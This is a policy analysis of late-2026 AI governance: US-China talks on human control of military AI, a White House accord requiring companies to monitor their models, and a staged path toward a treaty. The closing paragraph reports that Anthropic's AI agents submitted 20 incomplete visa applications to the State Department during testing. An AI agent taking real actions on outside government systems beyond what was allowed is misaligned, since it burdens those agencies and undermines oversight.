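*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold regular talks, the first by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other directly of serious incidents.

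Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. The agreement appears to extend a 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other military decisions. But neither side has said which actions count as major, or whether it is enough for an officer to approve a computer's recommendation in a few seconds.

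The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reports that nobody has said what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also said during the trip that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he is unlikely to have a treaty with an international inspectorate in mind. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

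The main company pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control: companies will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors, and give a committee of independent directors the power to require fixes. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

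The talks between the United States and China involve both leading states, one of the most important features that the longer-lasting regimes share. The planned incident channel also resembles the notifications and crisis centres that Russia and the United States still use. But the two governments have not announced any limits, so there is nothing yet for inspectors to check or for a technical body to tighten, and a country loses nothing by staying outside. The closest parallel is again the ozone convention of 1985, although that was a binding treaty and already provided for protocols with real limits.

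MIRI's team suggests a similar staged path. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and shared information, then give each other notice of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The governments are somewhere in the first stages. They have not announced plans to track chips or exchange lists of data centres. Those steps would be the most useful preparation for a treaty.

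The White House accord comes closer to verification because it involves outside auditors. But their reports go to each company's own directors, so they give China no assurance about American companies. The companies can also stop complying without notice or penalty. The pledges may still set a norm. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

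Some of this may become compulsory in the United States. Jay Clayton, who leads the government's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that it was considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One of his examples was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. The force has until early February 2027 to make its recommendations. A reporting rule would bind only companies under American law, but it would give the government reliable information to share with China if the incident channel comes into use.
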